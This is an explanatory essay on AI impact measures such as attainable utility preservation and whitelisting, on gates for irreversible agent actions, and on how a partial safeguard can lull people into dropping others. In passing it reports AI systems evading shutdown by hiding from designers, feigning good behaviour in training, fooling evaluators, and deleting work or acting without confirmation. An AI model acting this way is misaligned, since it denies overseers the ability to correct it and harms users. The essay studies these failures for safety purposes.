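# How a partial AI safety measure can create a false sense of security

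## Impact measures and the safeguards around them

An impact measure is a rule that scores how much an AI system's actions change the world, or change what anyone can still do in it, so that a designer can penalise or block large changes. Researchers proposed impact measures to deal with side effects, which are unrequested harms that a system causes while pursuing its goal. An impact measure is one kind of safeguard, which is anything that lowers the chance or size of harm from an AI system, from testing before release to the ability to withdraw the system afterwards. It is a partial safety measure because it covers some failures, under some conditions, and leaves the rest to other safeguards. If it appears to work, the people who build and deploy the system may decide that they need the other safeguards less, and total risk may rise. How serious this problem is depends first on what an impact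 measure does and which other safeguards are normally used with it.

### Why penalise change in general

Most of the research concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer sets the reward by writing a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome. The difficulty is what this function leaves out. *Impact Regularization*, by Turner and Multicore, gives the example of an agent that earns reward for crossing a room, and more for crossing sooner. Its best policy is to sprint across and make a huge mess, because the reward function doesn't penalize the mess.

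Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans split the ideal reward into two parts in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. One part describes the task, which a designer can usually write down. The other describes how the agent should treat everything else in its surroundings, and to write that down the designer would have to foresee every way the agent could do damage. A penalty on large changes is a coarse substitute for this second part, but people have already arranged much of their environment to suit themselves, so a large unplanned change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it.

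A designer could instead list the forbidden effects. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains that this is unattractive because deciding which effects are bad draws on the whole of human values, and a list protects only against effects its writer thought of. Suppose someone asks a very capable system to paint all cars pink, and it does so with self-replicating machines that keep replicating after the last car is painted. Few designers would have thought to forbid such machines specifically. A penalty on large side effects would apply to them anyway, provided someone can define "large" in a way a computer can use.

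### Attainable utility preservation

The best-known attempt at a definition is attainable utility preservation (AUP). *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduces it with the example of a robotic factory assistant. The designers can correct a mistake in the robot's reward that sends it to the wrong place, but if the robot breaks expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. Broken equipment would get in the way of nearly any goal that someone might give the robot. The designers may therefore be able to protect the goal they have in mind, but cannot fully write down, by preserving the robot's ability to pursue a range of other goals, even arbitrary ones.

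Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the rule in a form equivalent to this:

score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The terms are as follows.

- R(s, a) is the reward that the designer specified for taking action a in situation s.
- ∅ is the "no-op", the action of doing nothing, which serves as the point of comparison.
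- The index i runs over the auxiliary goals, a set of other reward functions that the designer supplies. The set need not contain the goal that the designer really has in mind.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the auxiliary value: the total reward, with later reward counting for less, that the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. It measures an ability. The agent's actual task remains the one in R.
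- λ is the weight, a number of zero or more that sets how heavily change counts against reward.

Take a robot that has to carry a parcel across a workshop, with a single auxiliary goal, reaching the storeroom. A short route earns a reward of 1.0, but on the way the robot shoves a crate against the storeroom door, which shifts the auxiliary value by 0.6 compared with doing nothing. A long route earns 0.9 and shifts the auxiliary value by only 0.1. If each route counts as one action, the scores at four weights are these:

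| Weight λ | Short route | Long route | Doing nothing | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 − 0.06 = 0.94 | 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89 | 0 | short route |
| 0.2 | 1.0 − 0.12 = 0.88 | 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88 | 0 | tie |
| 0.5 | 1.0 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 0 | long route |
| 10 | 1.0 − 6.00 = −5.00 | 0.9 − 1.00 = −0.10 | 0 | stays put |

The same formula thus protects the storeroom door, fails to protect it, or stops the robot altogether, depending on the weight somebody picks. Turner and his co-authors suggested in 2019 that designers start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does useful work. This is sensible, but the final setting then depends on what the designers happen to see while lowering it.

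The vertical bars in the formula mean that AUP penalises gains in ability as much as losses. Nobody minds if a robot becomes better at the right goal, but penalising gains also discourages an agent from avoiding correction. Suppose that doing nothing would lead the designers to shut the agent down. Hiding from them would then raise the agent's auxiliary values, because a running agent can achieve more than one that is switched off. AUP penalises this increase, whereas a penalty on losses alone would not.

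In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to produce careful behaviour. The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, a much larger game world based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns reward for building or clearing certain patterns, and the researchers count damage to other, green patterns as side effects. A single automatically generated auxiliary goal worked surprisingly well. On the task used for tuning, the AUP agent earned 98% of an ordinary agent's reward with just over half the side effects. Results varied on other tasks. AUP removed about 60% of the side effects in a task with randomly appearing cells, but only a quarter in a pruning task. At high penalty weights the agent stopped moving, as in the last row of the table.

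The main alternative is relative reachability, from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. It penalises an agent for reducing the number of situations it can still reach, compared with a baseline such as having done nothing, so irreversible changes receive the largest penalties.

### What the measure leaves to others

Researchers have had different uses in mind for impact measures, and none of them makes the measure sufficient by itself.

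An impact measure can act as a regulariser, which in machine learning is a penalty term that keeps a model from drawing extreme conclusions from limited data. By analogy, a system with only a rough estimate of what people want should avoid drastic action, and its designers can relax the penalty as the evidence improves. The designers still need another method to produce that estimate.

An impact penalty can also be a precaution during testing. Developers who do not yet trust a system may want to limit what it can do while they train and examine it, even if they do not plan to keep the penalty in the released version. The penalty makes examining the system less dangerous, but the developers still have to examine it and act on what they find.

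Impact measures can also limit the influence of a system built for one task, or only for answering questions, so that it does not reshape the world while doing its work. Someone still has to judge whether the task is a good one, because harmful acts such as forging a signature or sending a private file to the wrong person change very little in the world.

The original case for AUP makes its dependence on people explicit. Turner and colleagues describe writing a reward function as a repeated game in which the designers specify a reward, watch what the agent does, and correct the reward. The penalty is meant to keep correction possible, which helps only if the designers keep watching. Arbital likewise suggests a fallback in which the measure sorts a plan's effects by size to help human operators decide which ones to ask about. Even a measure without the loopholes found in existing ones would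 leave this work to people.

### The other safeguards and why they multiply

Google DeepMind's plan for safe development of very capable systems, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out, gives a good picture of what else can surround a deployed system:

- Before release, evaluators test whether the system has dangerous capabilities, and red teams, people who attack it on purpose, look for ways around its protections.
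- During training, developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests.
- In use, automatic monitors and human reviewers watch what the system does and pass suspicious cases to more capable checkers.
- Access controls restrict the riskiest abilities to vetted users, and limit which data and tools the system itself can reach.
- Sandboxing confines the system to an environment in which its mistakes cannot spread.
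- The system checks with its user before it takes important and irreversible actions.
- Developers release the system in stages, so that problems show up while few people depend on it.
- Security measures keep outsiders from stealing the model.

Operators also need the ability to withdraw a system that misbehaves, along with logs that let them work out what happened.

The case for having many such layers is arithmetical. A safeguard's miss rate is the probability that it fails to stop a harmful action that reaches it. The probability that a harmful action gets through two layers is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate on the actions the first has missed. If the failures are independent, the second layer's miss rate on those actions is the same as its ordinary miss rate, so two layers that each miss one harmful action in ten together miss one in a hundred.

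Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend the example to ten layers, each with a miss rate of 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 0.1 if they always fail together, in which case nine of the layers add nothing. Real systems lie somewhere between. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful actions, and the second fails in half of the cases where the first does, the pair misses 5%. That is five times the rate expected if they failed independently, even though each layer still misses only 10% when tested alone.

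A common-cause failure is an engineering term for several safeguards failing together for the same reason. For instance, an impact penalty and an approval prompt might both rely on one model's prediction of what an action will do. If the prediction missed an effect, that effect would trigger neither the penalty nor the prompt.

It is hard to say how common such overlaps are. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failures. Their comparison is theoretical and deals mainly with methods for training or designing a safe model. They left out monitoring and governance controls, which they regard as promising additions because these work so differently from the techniques they compared.

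### Impact measures in 2025 and 2026

The early experiments used game worlds, but many systems now in use are language-model agents, programs in which a language model calls tools to edit files, send messages or make bookings. The original penalty is hard to apply to them because nobody can compute how well such an agent could pursue every auxiliary goal after each possible action.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid this by replacing the auxiliary values with scores from a panel of overseers, which may be smaller language models. The penalty on an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and their scores for a cautious default. The penalty's weight automatically rises after the agent does observable harm and falls a little after each safe action, so the long-run rate of harm settles at or below a target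 chosen by the operator. In tests with language-model agents, the actual harm rates came close to the targets.

This method is the most direct descendant of AUP in recent work, and it removes the need to choose the weight by hand. But it adjusts the weight based on the harm people have observed, so a long period without observed harm makes the agent less cautious. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend it as a complement to monitoring individual actions.

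Other recent work is related but doesn't use a penalty of this kind. The 2025 edition of Arb Research's yearly survey of technical AI safety includes research on systems that settle for a good enough result instead of the maximum. *HarvestBench* (2026) places itself in the same tradition as AUP and relative reachability, but it is a test of whether language-model agents will give something up to avoid killing animals. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, so how much a model avoids unspecified side effects seems to depend on what would be harmed.

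A simpler relative of the impact measure, the gate on irreversible actions, has spread more readily. Software checks each tool call before it runs and, if the effects would be hard to undo, blocks the call or asks a person for approval. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, has an automatic check on actions. Like an impact measure, a gate needs no list of every bad outcome, but it usually sorts actions into a few fixed classes instead of weighing the size of a change against the value of the task, as an impact measure does.

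Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trace their concern to research on side effects in reinforcement learning. They label each tool according to whether it only computes, reads, writes or does something destructive. Destructive calls require the user's confirmation, and these include sending email, because it cannot be undone. Before any special training, a small open model made 94 deletions and sends without confirmation on one of their test sets. Training improved its behavior with familiar tools but carried over only partly to new ones. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, already lets toolmakers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but these marks are advisory.

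Gates can prevent damage even when an agent's judgement remains poor. In the experiments in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), many agents undid or deleted correct work after being falsely accused of error. A gate on irreversible actions cut this over-correction by about 72%, but it did less than other remedies to stop agents from confessing to mistakes they had not made.

Such safeguards often make agents less useful. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces a gate that searches for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed action and vetoes the action if it cannot find a good enough one. Task performance improved in only eight of eighteen combinations of model and domain. Weaker agents handling airline bookings tended to do better with the gate, while stronger agents often did worse. These results do not settle whether the gate made anyone safer, because task performance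 does not measure harm prevented.

Citing relative reachability as a precedent, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort tool calls into five classes in *Can You Undo It?*, from calls that only read to those that nobody can take back, such as disclosing information to outsiders. By default, their gate asks a person to approve calls in the upper three classes. When they replayed recorded runs of an agent, the gate would have asked for approval in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action, while a simpler rule that asked about every write would have done so in 18. The gate catches the other 11 only if it treats anything the agent reads on the web as a possible source of exposure. The classes are also less settled than these results suggest. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of the draft labels with AI help, only 75 matched. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have asked for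 approval 1,904 times, or about three times for every two runs, and a person has to read each request before answering.

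## The argument that a helpful measure can raise total risk

A person who has to answer three approval requests for every two runs will welcome a reason to answer fewer, such as an impact measure that seems to be working. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, described this danger in a 2018 comment on one of the early impact measures. The exchange that followed contains most of the argument and the main objections to it.

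### The exchange over whitelisting

Alex Turner, who later led the work on AUP, proposed the measure, called whitelisting, in *Worrying about the Vase*, which he published as TurnTrout on 16 June 2018. The agent holds beliefs about what each object around it is. When its actions change those beliefs, such as when a probable vase becomes probable shards, it is penalized in proportion to the change. Changes that resemble those on a list of permitted examples are not penalized. The designer doesn't have to forbid breaking vases, only leave that change off the list.

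Turner tested the idea in 100 small, randomly generated grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. The whitelisting agent completed every level without side effects, provided its sensors were not too noisy. Turner called the measure an additional precaution and was fairly confident that it would help with short- and medium-term AI safety. But he doubted its "robustness to scale", meaning that it might stop working as systems became more capable. One known fault was "clinginess", in which an agent trying to prevent every unlisted change may also stop people from making such changes, or put objects into protective storage.

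Demski made two objections in the comments on *Worrying about the Vase*. The first was that a safeguard should at least not make a safe system unsafe, and that a clingy agent would fail this test. The second was that if researchers developed many methods that keep present systems from breaking vases but fail badly on very intelligent ones, safety-minded people might come to think that using those methods was enough precaution. Demski therefore thought it best to discourage researchers from counting such work as AI safety research.

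Turner thought this possible but unlikely. Turner did not expect DeepMind to announce that it had implemented whitelisting and was ready to switch the system on, and thought anyone who would make that mistake had probably never been thinking about catastrophic risk. Turner also expected incremental work to teach people where the difficulty lies. A newcomer might accept whitelisting as a solid idea that needed some engineering, then discover step by step how it fails. Keeping near-term researchers at a distance seemed more dangerous to Turner, because they would then hear less about the long-term problem.

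In reply, Demski changed the claim to say that the people at risk of confusion were those around the field more than the researchers in it. Funders might spend money meant for extinction-level risks on something else, and outsiders would find it harder to tell who was working on those risks or how much of the problem remained. Demski agreed that research has to be incremental, and said that a post presenting whitelisting as "something interesting which doesn't work" would have drawn no objection. The confident sentence about short- and medium-term safety had prompted the comment.

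Turner found this version more sensible and granted that some funders with few connections to the field might get confused. But Turner argued that authors could largely avoid the problem by stating clearly where a method would break, and that people who cite such work to dismiss larger risks have usually already made up their minds. Demski apologised for antagonising a newcomer and admitted to another commenter that winning people over with better work, which now seemed to Demski the right approach, did not fit well with the original call for exclusion. Turner still thought it fair to say that the work helped in the short term, and Demski still thought this was the wrong way to justify it.

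Turner's remark about DeepMind is a good answer to the idea that an expert laboratory would replace all its other safeguards with one technique. But safeguards can weaken in less dramatic ways. A manager may shorten a round of testing, or a customer may stop reading approval requests, without anyone declaring the system safe. One reader in the same thread also said that the introductions they had found seemed to treat low impact as a primary safety mechanism rather than a backup.

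Climate policy offers some support for the claim that researchers learn caution from incremental research. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* (Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker, 2021) recounts the history of ocean iron fertilisation, a proposal to grow algae that would carry carbon to the ocean floor. Critics feared that even harmless experiments would distract governments from cutting emissions. Instead, more than a dozen field experiments cast doubt on whether the method worked, and policymakers turned to other options. The experiments had this effect because they exposed the method's weakness. Developers can't learn the same way from a measure that passes every test they can run and fails only on systems nobody has built yet. Turner's newcomer learns about clinginess only if somebody works out the failure in advance, as Turner did.

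### Four premises

Without the particulars of whitelisting, the worry comes to this:

1. The measure appears to work, in tests or in the use seen so far.
2. It does not work in the case that matters, for example on a much more capable system or in a rare emergency.
3. Because it appears to work, people drop or weaken other safeguards.
4. The protection they lose in this way exceeds the protection that the measure provides.

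If all four are true, total risk is higher with the measure than without it. The first two allow the measure to be useful. It may prevent a great many broken vases and still fail in the one situation that accounts for most of the expected harm. The third describes displacement, the dropping or weakening of other safeguards because a new measure is in place. Without displacement, a useless measure wastes money and effort but leaves the older protection where it was. (Demski's complaint about clinginess is a different matter, because a clingy agent could do damage even if everybody around it stayed as careful as before.)

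Whitelisting appeared to work in the grid worlds, and Turner himself raised doubts about capable systems. The two of them disagreed about whether anyone would become less careful. Neither tried to estimate how much protection would be lost, so they barely examined the fourth premise.

Turner has since given another reason to doubt that the method would carry over. In a note later added to the post, Turner describes its view that reward functions specify an agent's goals as a misconception. On this newer view, reward shapes what a system learns during training, but the system need not end up pursuing reward. If so, a designer who adds an impact penalty to the reward cannot assume that the trained system will try to avoid large changes. It may have learned habits that happened to avoid penalties in the training worlds.

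The premise about lost protection has a close parallel in the debate about climate engineering, which means deliberately intervening in the climate to counteract warming. Morrow (2014), in *Ethical aspects of the mitigation obstruction argument against climate engineering research*, asks why it would be bad if such research led governments to cut emissions less. Some reduction in effort might be justified if the new technology seemed likely to be effective enough. But a large enough or badly planned reduction could leave the world worse off than if the research had stopped. Whether displacement is harmful therefore depends on how much protection people give up and what they get in return.

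### How people come to feel too safe

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a false sense of security as one of four ways alignment work could backfire. They define alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. They are concerned mainly about false security among "deployment decision-makers", such as senior staff at AI companies and regulators, but also in society at large. They describe three ways it could arise and add a possible fourth in a footnote.

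People may misjudge a particular system. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, and the human evaluators believed it had succeeded. A misaligned system might also behave well during training so that its developers deploy it. Developers may also believe their protections against misuse are sufficient, only for users to find ways around them. In each case, decision-makers release a system they would have held back had they known more.

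People may instead judge present systems correctly but underestimate the risk from future ones. If a technique makes the risk from today's systems very low, the public may conclude that AI risk is low in general, and governments then see little need for rules about more capable systems. This route comes closest to Demski's original complaint.

Guest and colleagues illustrate the argument with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which was blatantly misaligned. Microsoft could apparently have improved it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They suggest that its failure to do so may have been good for the world, because the episode made more people aware of alignment problems and did little harm. The example is vivid but only weak support for the argument. Nobody observed what the public would have believed about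 a better-behaved Sydney, and such a warning is valuable only if the damage stays small, so it would be reckless to leave a fault in place to raise awareness.

In the third route, safety-washing, somebody gains from the false impression. The term, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to safety work that a developer does more to appear safe than to reduce risk. Such work may improve the company's reputation or help it avoid regulation and boycotts. Safety-washing is hard to detect because the same technique often makes a product both safer and more useful, so a company can describe ordinary product improvement as safety work. Guest and colleagues add that it makes good work harder to reward, since outsiders can no longer tell which work is valuable. The company itself may know exactly how little its measure does while its customers and regulators become less cautious.

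The footnote concerns risks that the measure never covered. Suppose developers train a language model to refuse to give advice on using viruses as weapons. Even if the training succeeds completely, the model may still give advice on other pathogens, and the people who decide on its release may not realise this. Whitelisting has a similar gap. Turner pointed out that it would not penalise an agent for erasing a hard drive with powerful magnets, because the object is still a hard drive after its data is gone. An operator who watched the agent walk carefully around the vases could easily assume that it would be as careful with data.

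Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that there is a gap of this sort in frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which leading AI companies set out their own precautions. Under these frameworks, companies mostly check whether a model stays within limits they have set, but harm arises from the model together with the people, tools and institutions around it. Meeting every requirement may therefore reassure people without showing that the risk to society is acceptable. Singhal grants that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can reduce real risk. The argument is conceptual, and it makes overconfidence plausible but does not show that overconfidence has led any company to drop a safeguard.

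Guest and colleagues do not conclude that people should do less alignment work. They expect that developers and public institutions can reduce the problem enough to make the work very beneficial overall, for instance by using outside audits and keeping the ability to withdraw a system.

### Three reasons for dropping a safeguard

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when protection improves. It covers several kinds of behaviour that call for different responses.

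Someone may overrate the new measure and become less cautious as a result. This is called the lulling effect, and researchers have tried to quantify it for safety devices in other fields. All the routes Guest and colleagues list lead to this effect, although in safety-washing the person who promotes the measure is usually not the one who overrates it.

Someone may also take more risk because others will bear part of the harm. This is cost-shifting, and economists call it moral hazard when the person is insured or protected. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument* gives the example of a shop owner who is well insured against theft and takes less trouble to lock up at night. The owner may know the risk of burglary perfectly well, but the insurer would cover much of the loss.

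Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, hypothesize a similar effect in AI agents that can automatically undo their mistakes. Before an agent acts, its software can estimate how likely the action is to match what the user wanted, and ask for confirmation if the estimate is too low. Developers dislike these interruptions, so once failed steps are easy to reverse, they may accept lower estimates and let the agent guess more often. The developers get a smoother product, but other people have to deal with the constant reversals and the wider risk they create. Some steps cannot be reversed, such as paying a deposit that the user forfeits if a rental application fails. Nobody has yet measured the hypothesized effect in working systems.

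Finally, the new measure may give more protection for the same resources than the old one, in which case dropping the old one is reasonable. Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, compare this choice to that of a patient who exercises a sensible amount and cuts back very slightly after a doctor prescribes statins. Reynolds (2015), in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation concern*, argues on economic grounds that replacing some of one protection with another can bring a net benefit. Governments already promote measures that can lead to such replacement, including adaptation to a warmer climate.

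Writers often use "moral hazard" for all of this, which hides the differences. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) says that people have disputed the term since insurers introduced it in the nineteenth century. Some used it to mean burning down one's own property to collect the insurance money, and others used it to mean ordinary carelessness. *Distinguishing morale hazard from moral hazard in geoengineering* (Lockley and Coffman, 2016) finds that the term has generally been misapplied in the climate debate, and suggests that this may be why experiments have had trouble detecting the effect. An experiment designed to detect people exploiting a protection could well miss people who have just become careless.

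Jebari and colleagues also object to treating the two protections as alternatives. An insurer can only set the terms of a policy, they argue, but a government can introduce a new technology and also act to preserve the older effort. Talk of a trade-off may itself encourage people to make one. AI developers can likewise install an impact measure and keep their reviewers, though they may not want to.

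### When displacement does net harm

A designer who judges the measure correctly, bears all the harm and has no rivals cannot lose by having it. Let x stand for a set of other safeguards, C(x) for what they cost, and H(x) for the expected harm that remains. With the measure in place, the expected harm becomes H′(x), which is never greater than H(x), assuming that the measure itself causes no damage. The measure is free. If the designer's best choice of safeguards was x₀ before and is x₁ now, then:

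C(x₁) + H′(x₁) ≤ C(x₀) + H′(x₀) ≤ C(x₀) + H(x₀)

The left-hand inequality holds because the designer could have kept the old safeguards and would change them only to lower the total of costs and harm. The right-hand inequality holds because the measure never adds harm. Together, they mean that the total cannot rise.

However, harm can rise even when the combined cost of harm and safeguards falls. Suppose a firm uses an agent to manage its own accounts and expects $100,000 of damage a year without safeguards. Human review halves the damage and costs $40,000, so the firm pays for it, bringing the total cost to $90,000. The firm then gets a free impact measure that removes 40% of the damage that would otherwise occur. The total would be $70,000 with both safeguards but $60,000 with the measure alone, so the firm drops the review. Its expected damage rises from $50,000 to $60,000, but its total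 cost falls by $30,000.

The fourth premise has been true throughout, since the review prevented more damage than the measure does. Higher risk alone therefore does not show that the measure did net harm. The measure did net harm only if at least one of the assumptions about the designer is false.

A second hypothetical firm has the same agent, damage and review. It has tested the measure only on routine payments and believes the measure removes 90% of the damage. In real use, the measure removes 5%. The firm drops the review, expecting a total cost of $10,000. The actual cost is $95,000, more than it paid before it had the measure. The firm would have kept the review if it had known that the measure removed only 5% of the damage.

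A third company sells a travel-booking agent. The expected damage is again $100,000, but customers bear four-fifths of it in lost deposits and missed flights. A review that halves the damage costs only $8,000. Before the measure, the company's own total is $18,000 with the review and $20,000 without it, so it reviews. With a measure that removes 40% of the damage, as the company correctly believes, its total is $14,000 with the review and $12,000 without it, so it drops the review. The total for the company and its customers then rises from $58,000 to $60,000. Better information would not change the company's decision, but a rule that made it pay for all the damage would lead it to review again. A related problem is the dangerous valley, in which a system is safe enough for its developer to gain from deploying it but not safe enough for society to gain.

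A race can produce the same result even when nobody is mistaken and each developer pays for its own damage. Suppose two rivals each face $100,000 of expected damage, which a $5,000 review would halve. A company that drops the review while its rival keeps it can release sooner and take $30,000 of the rival's income. Without the measure, dropping the review would gain a company $35,000 but add $50,000 of damage, so both keep it. The measure removes 40% of the damage, so dropping the review now adds only $30,000, and each company does better to drop it whatever the other does. When both drop it, neither takes income from the other, and each company's combined damage and review costs are $60,000, up from $55,000 before the measure. The proof for the single designer does not apply here because a company that keeps its old safeguards no longer gets its old result once its rival drops the review.

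| Invented case | Review only | Measure only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm managing its own accounts | $90,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 |
| Firm that overrates the measure | $90,000 | $95,000 | $87,500 |
| Travel company and its customers together | $58,000 | $60,000 | $38,000 |
| Each of two rivals | $55,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |

The figures are yearly totals of expected damage and review costs. In the last three rows, using the measure and keeping the review gives the best result. Accurate testing could lead the firm that overrates the measure to do both, and full liability could lead the travel company to do so. The rivals already have good information and pay for their own damage, so they would need an agreement or a rule that binds them both.

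## How a measure can appear to work when it does not

The invented firm that overrated its measure had tested it only on routine payments, where it worked well. The firm mistakenly treated this as evidence about every other kind of payment. According to the first two premises of the argument, the developers of an impact measure may be in the same position, with a measure that appears to work in tests and use so far but fails in the case that matters.

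Much of the case for the second premise comes from people who built such measures. In 2019 Oliver Habryka recommended a research grant for Alex Turner, but added that work on impact measures was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Turner (2019) asked about the reasons for this view and offered a first list. Victoria Krakovna, who had led the work on relative reachability, replied with a ranked list of concerns. Two other alignment researchers, Daniel Filan and Wei Dai, doubted that such measures would work outside simple models.

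### What small worlds leave out

A grid world contains a few kinds of object, and its designer knows which of them matter and can arrange things so that an agent that does nothing does no harm. Dai thought that impact measures might work well in toy models but be hard or impossible to use in the real world, where what counts as a bad side effect is too complex to define easily.

Doing nothing, for instance, is a poor standard of safety for an agent driving a car on a highway, because it would probably end in a crash, as Lindner and colleagues point out. AUP compares each action with doing nothing, so it would count steering round a bend as a large change, because an intact car can reach many places that a wrecked one cannot. Comparing each action with never having acted at all does not help either if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving. Lindner and colleagues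 regard choosing a safe comparison for such tasks as an open problem. Tests on a cleaning robot would not reveal this problem, because the robot can safely stand still.

A measure can also improve the number that people watch while the harm gets worse. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system looks for the reaction that gives the most product for the least waste. That waste may be mostly toxic, when another reaction would have produced more waste but all of it harmless. A manager who tracked total waste would see it fall. Changing the penalty's weight does not help, because a high weight shuts down the plant and a low one leaves the risk of toxic waste.

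Small simulated worlds can expose faults like these if someone already suspects the fault and builds a world to show it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* uses a world with a box to examine a simple penalty on irreversible change. The agent gets the maximum penalty whichever way it pushes the box, so it has no reason to choose the safe path over one that leaves the box stuck in a corner. AUP distinguishes the two paths because a box stuck in a corner rules out more goals.

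### A penalty too weak to matter

Filan objected that any computer doing important work changes the world a great deal. It gives off heat, which moves the air and alters later weather. It also changes when people do things, and therefore whom they meet and which children they have. A measure that counted all this would mostly reflect things nobody cares about. Krakovna listed the same problem first.

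Such noise makes it harder to choose a weight. Suppose a careful plan earns a reward of 0.9. A careless plan earns 1.0 but breaks something valuable, which adds 1 to the measured change. If the measure counts nothing else, any weight λ above 0.1 makes the agent careful. Now suppose that every plan also shifts the measure by 100 through its effects on air and traffic. The scores become:

- careful plan: 0.9 − 100λ
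- careless plan: 1.0 − 101λ
- doing nothing: 0

The careful plan still beats the careless one only if the weight λ is above 0.1, but it beats doing nothing only if λ is below 0.009, so no weight makes the agent work carefully. Designers who want the agent to do anything have to set λ below about 0.01, and at that weight the agent breaks things.

Lindner and colleagues describe the same choice between an agent that never acts and one that the penalty barely restrains. The problem is worst when ordinary actions, such as moving about, have chaotic effects. If only unusual actions do, such as firing weapons, penalizing them heavily does little to limit the agent's usefulness. Even when some penalty weights make the agent both useful and safe, their range can be small, so designers who lower the weight in fixed steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

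A weight can also be high enough during testing but too low afterwards. At a weight of 0.5, the parcel robot in the workshop takes the long route, which scores 0.85, over the short route, which scores 0.70. If new shelving later slows the long route, so that it earns 0.6 instead of 0.9, its score falls to 0.55. The robot then takes the short route and shoves the crate against the storeroom door. The formula and the weight are the same as before, but the robot would now give up more reward by taking the long route.

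### Effects the agent cannot foresee

A penalty can apply only to effects that the agent's model of the world includes. According to Turner, a measure may miss large effects unless the agent predicts nearly as well as a person.

Krakovna thought this limit could be partly useful. An agent that cannot see air molecules will treat two rooms as the same if they differ only in their air molecules, much as people do. But an agent that cannot detect poisonous gas will treat a room full of it as safe. People cannot always detect such gas either, so giving the agent human senses would not be enough.

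Krakovna concluded that a useful measure probably cannot be wholly independent of human values, but thought it would be enough if designing the measure were easier than teaching a system everything people value. One existing method learns what to leave alone from how people have arranged their surroundings. But Filan suspected that choosing the right representation of the world would take about as much human input as teaching values directly, in which case designers could teach the values and do without the measure. Filan called this suspicion more of an impression than a belief.

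People usually hold one another responsible only for effects they could easily have predicted. Krakovna warned that a measure that followed this rule might give an agent a reason to cause harm through chains of events too complex for the measure to count. The easiest remedy Krakovna could see was to limit how well the agent predicts the effects of its actions, which would make it less useful. Lindner and colleagues reject that remedy because an agent needs to predict consequences to avoid side effects. They add that an advanced system might gain from changing how it represents the world, and its designers would then no longer control how much detail the measure covers. A measure that suits one version of a system may therefore fail on the next.

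### Effects that come later

The simplest way to include later effects is to compare the two possible worlds a fixed number of steps after the action. This misses anything that happens after that point, as *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* acknowledges. If the measure compares the worlds after three steps, and the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will smash it after five, the penalty for the vase is zero. A test that ended after three steps would record no damage either.

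Longer forecasts need an assumption about what the agent does next, and the early version of AUP assumes that it does nothing. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that goes out shopping. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. The agent is penalized for the vase as soon as it opens the door, because the forecast assumes it won't close the door. Closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty, so the agent has no reason to do it.

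Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted restores this reason but creates another fault. Suppose an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. It could collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have stayed on the belt without the agent. A test that stopped when the agent collected its reward would show a rescued vase and miss the agent putting it back.

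Delay also weakens AUP's protection against agents that avoid correction. The penalty compares an action with a single step of doing nothing. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, stopping them changes its abilities greatly. If they plan to do it in five minutes, the agent could wait one step and still stop them, so the penalty for stopping them now is close to zero, as Turner noted. Turner suggested, among other options, comparing the agent's abilities after a week's wait instead.

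### Effects through other agents

Stuart Armstrong, who had designed earlier impact measures, found a fault in AUP that has been harder to repair. He imagines a robot in a long corridor whose task is to get a blue button pressed. Alcoves along the wall hold teleporters, and a robot that reaches one can from then on go anywhere instantly, which represents becoming very powerful. The auxiliary goal is to reach a red button that is accessible only by teleporting. The robot's ability to reach it depends on its distance from the nearest teleporter, so AUP penalises the robot for moving nearer or farther away. If the penalty is large enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from a teleporter, and presses the blue button. An observer would reasonably count this as a success.

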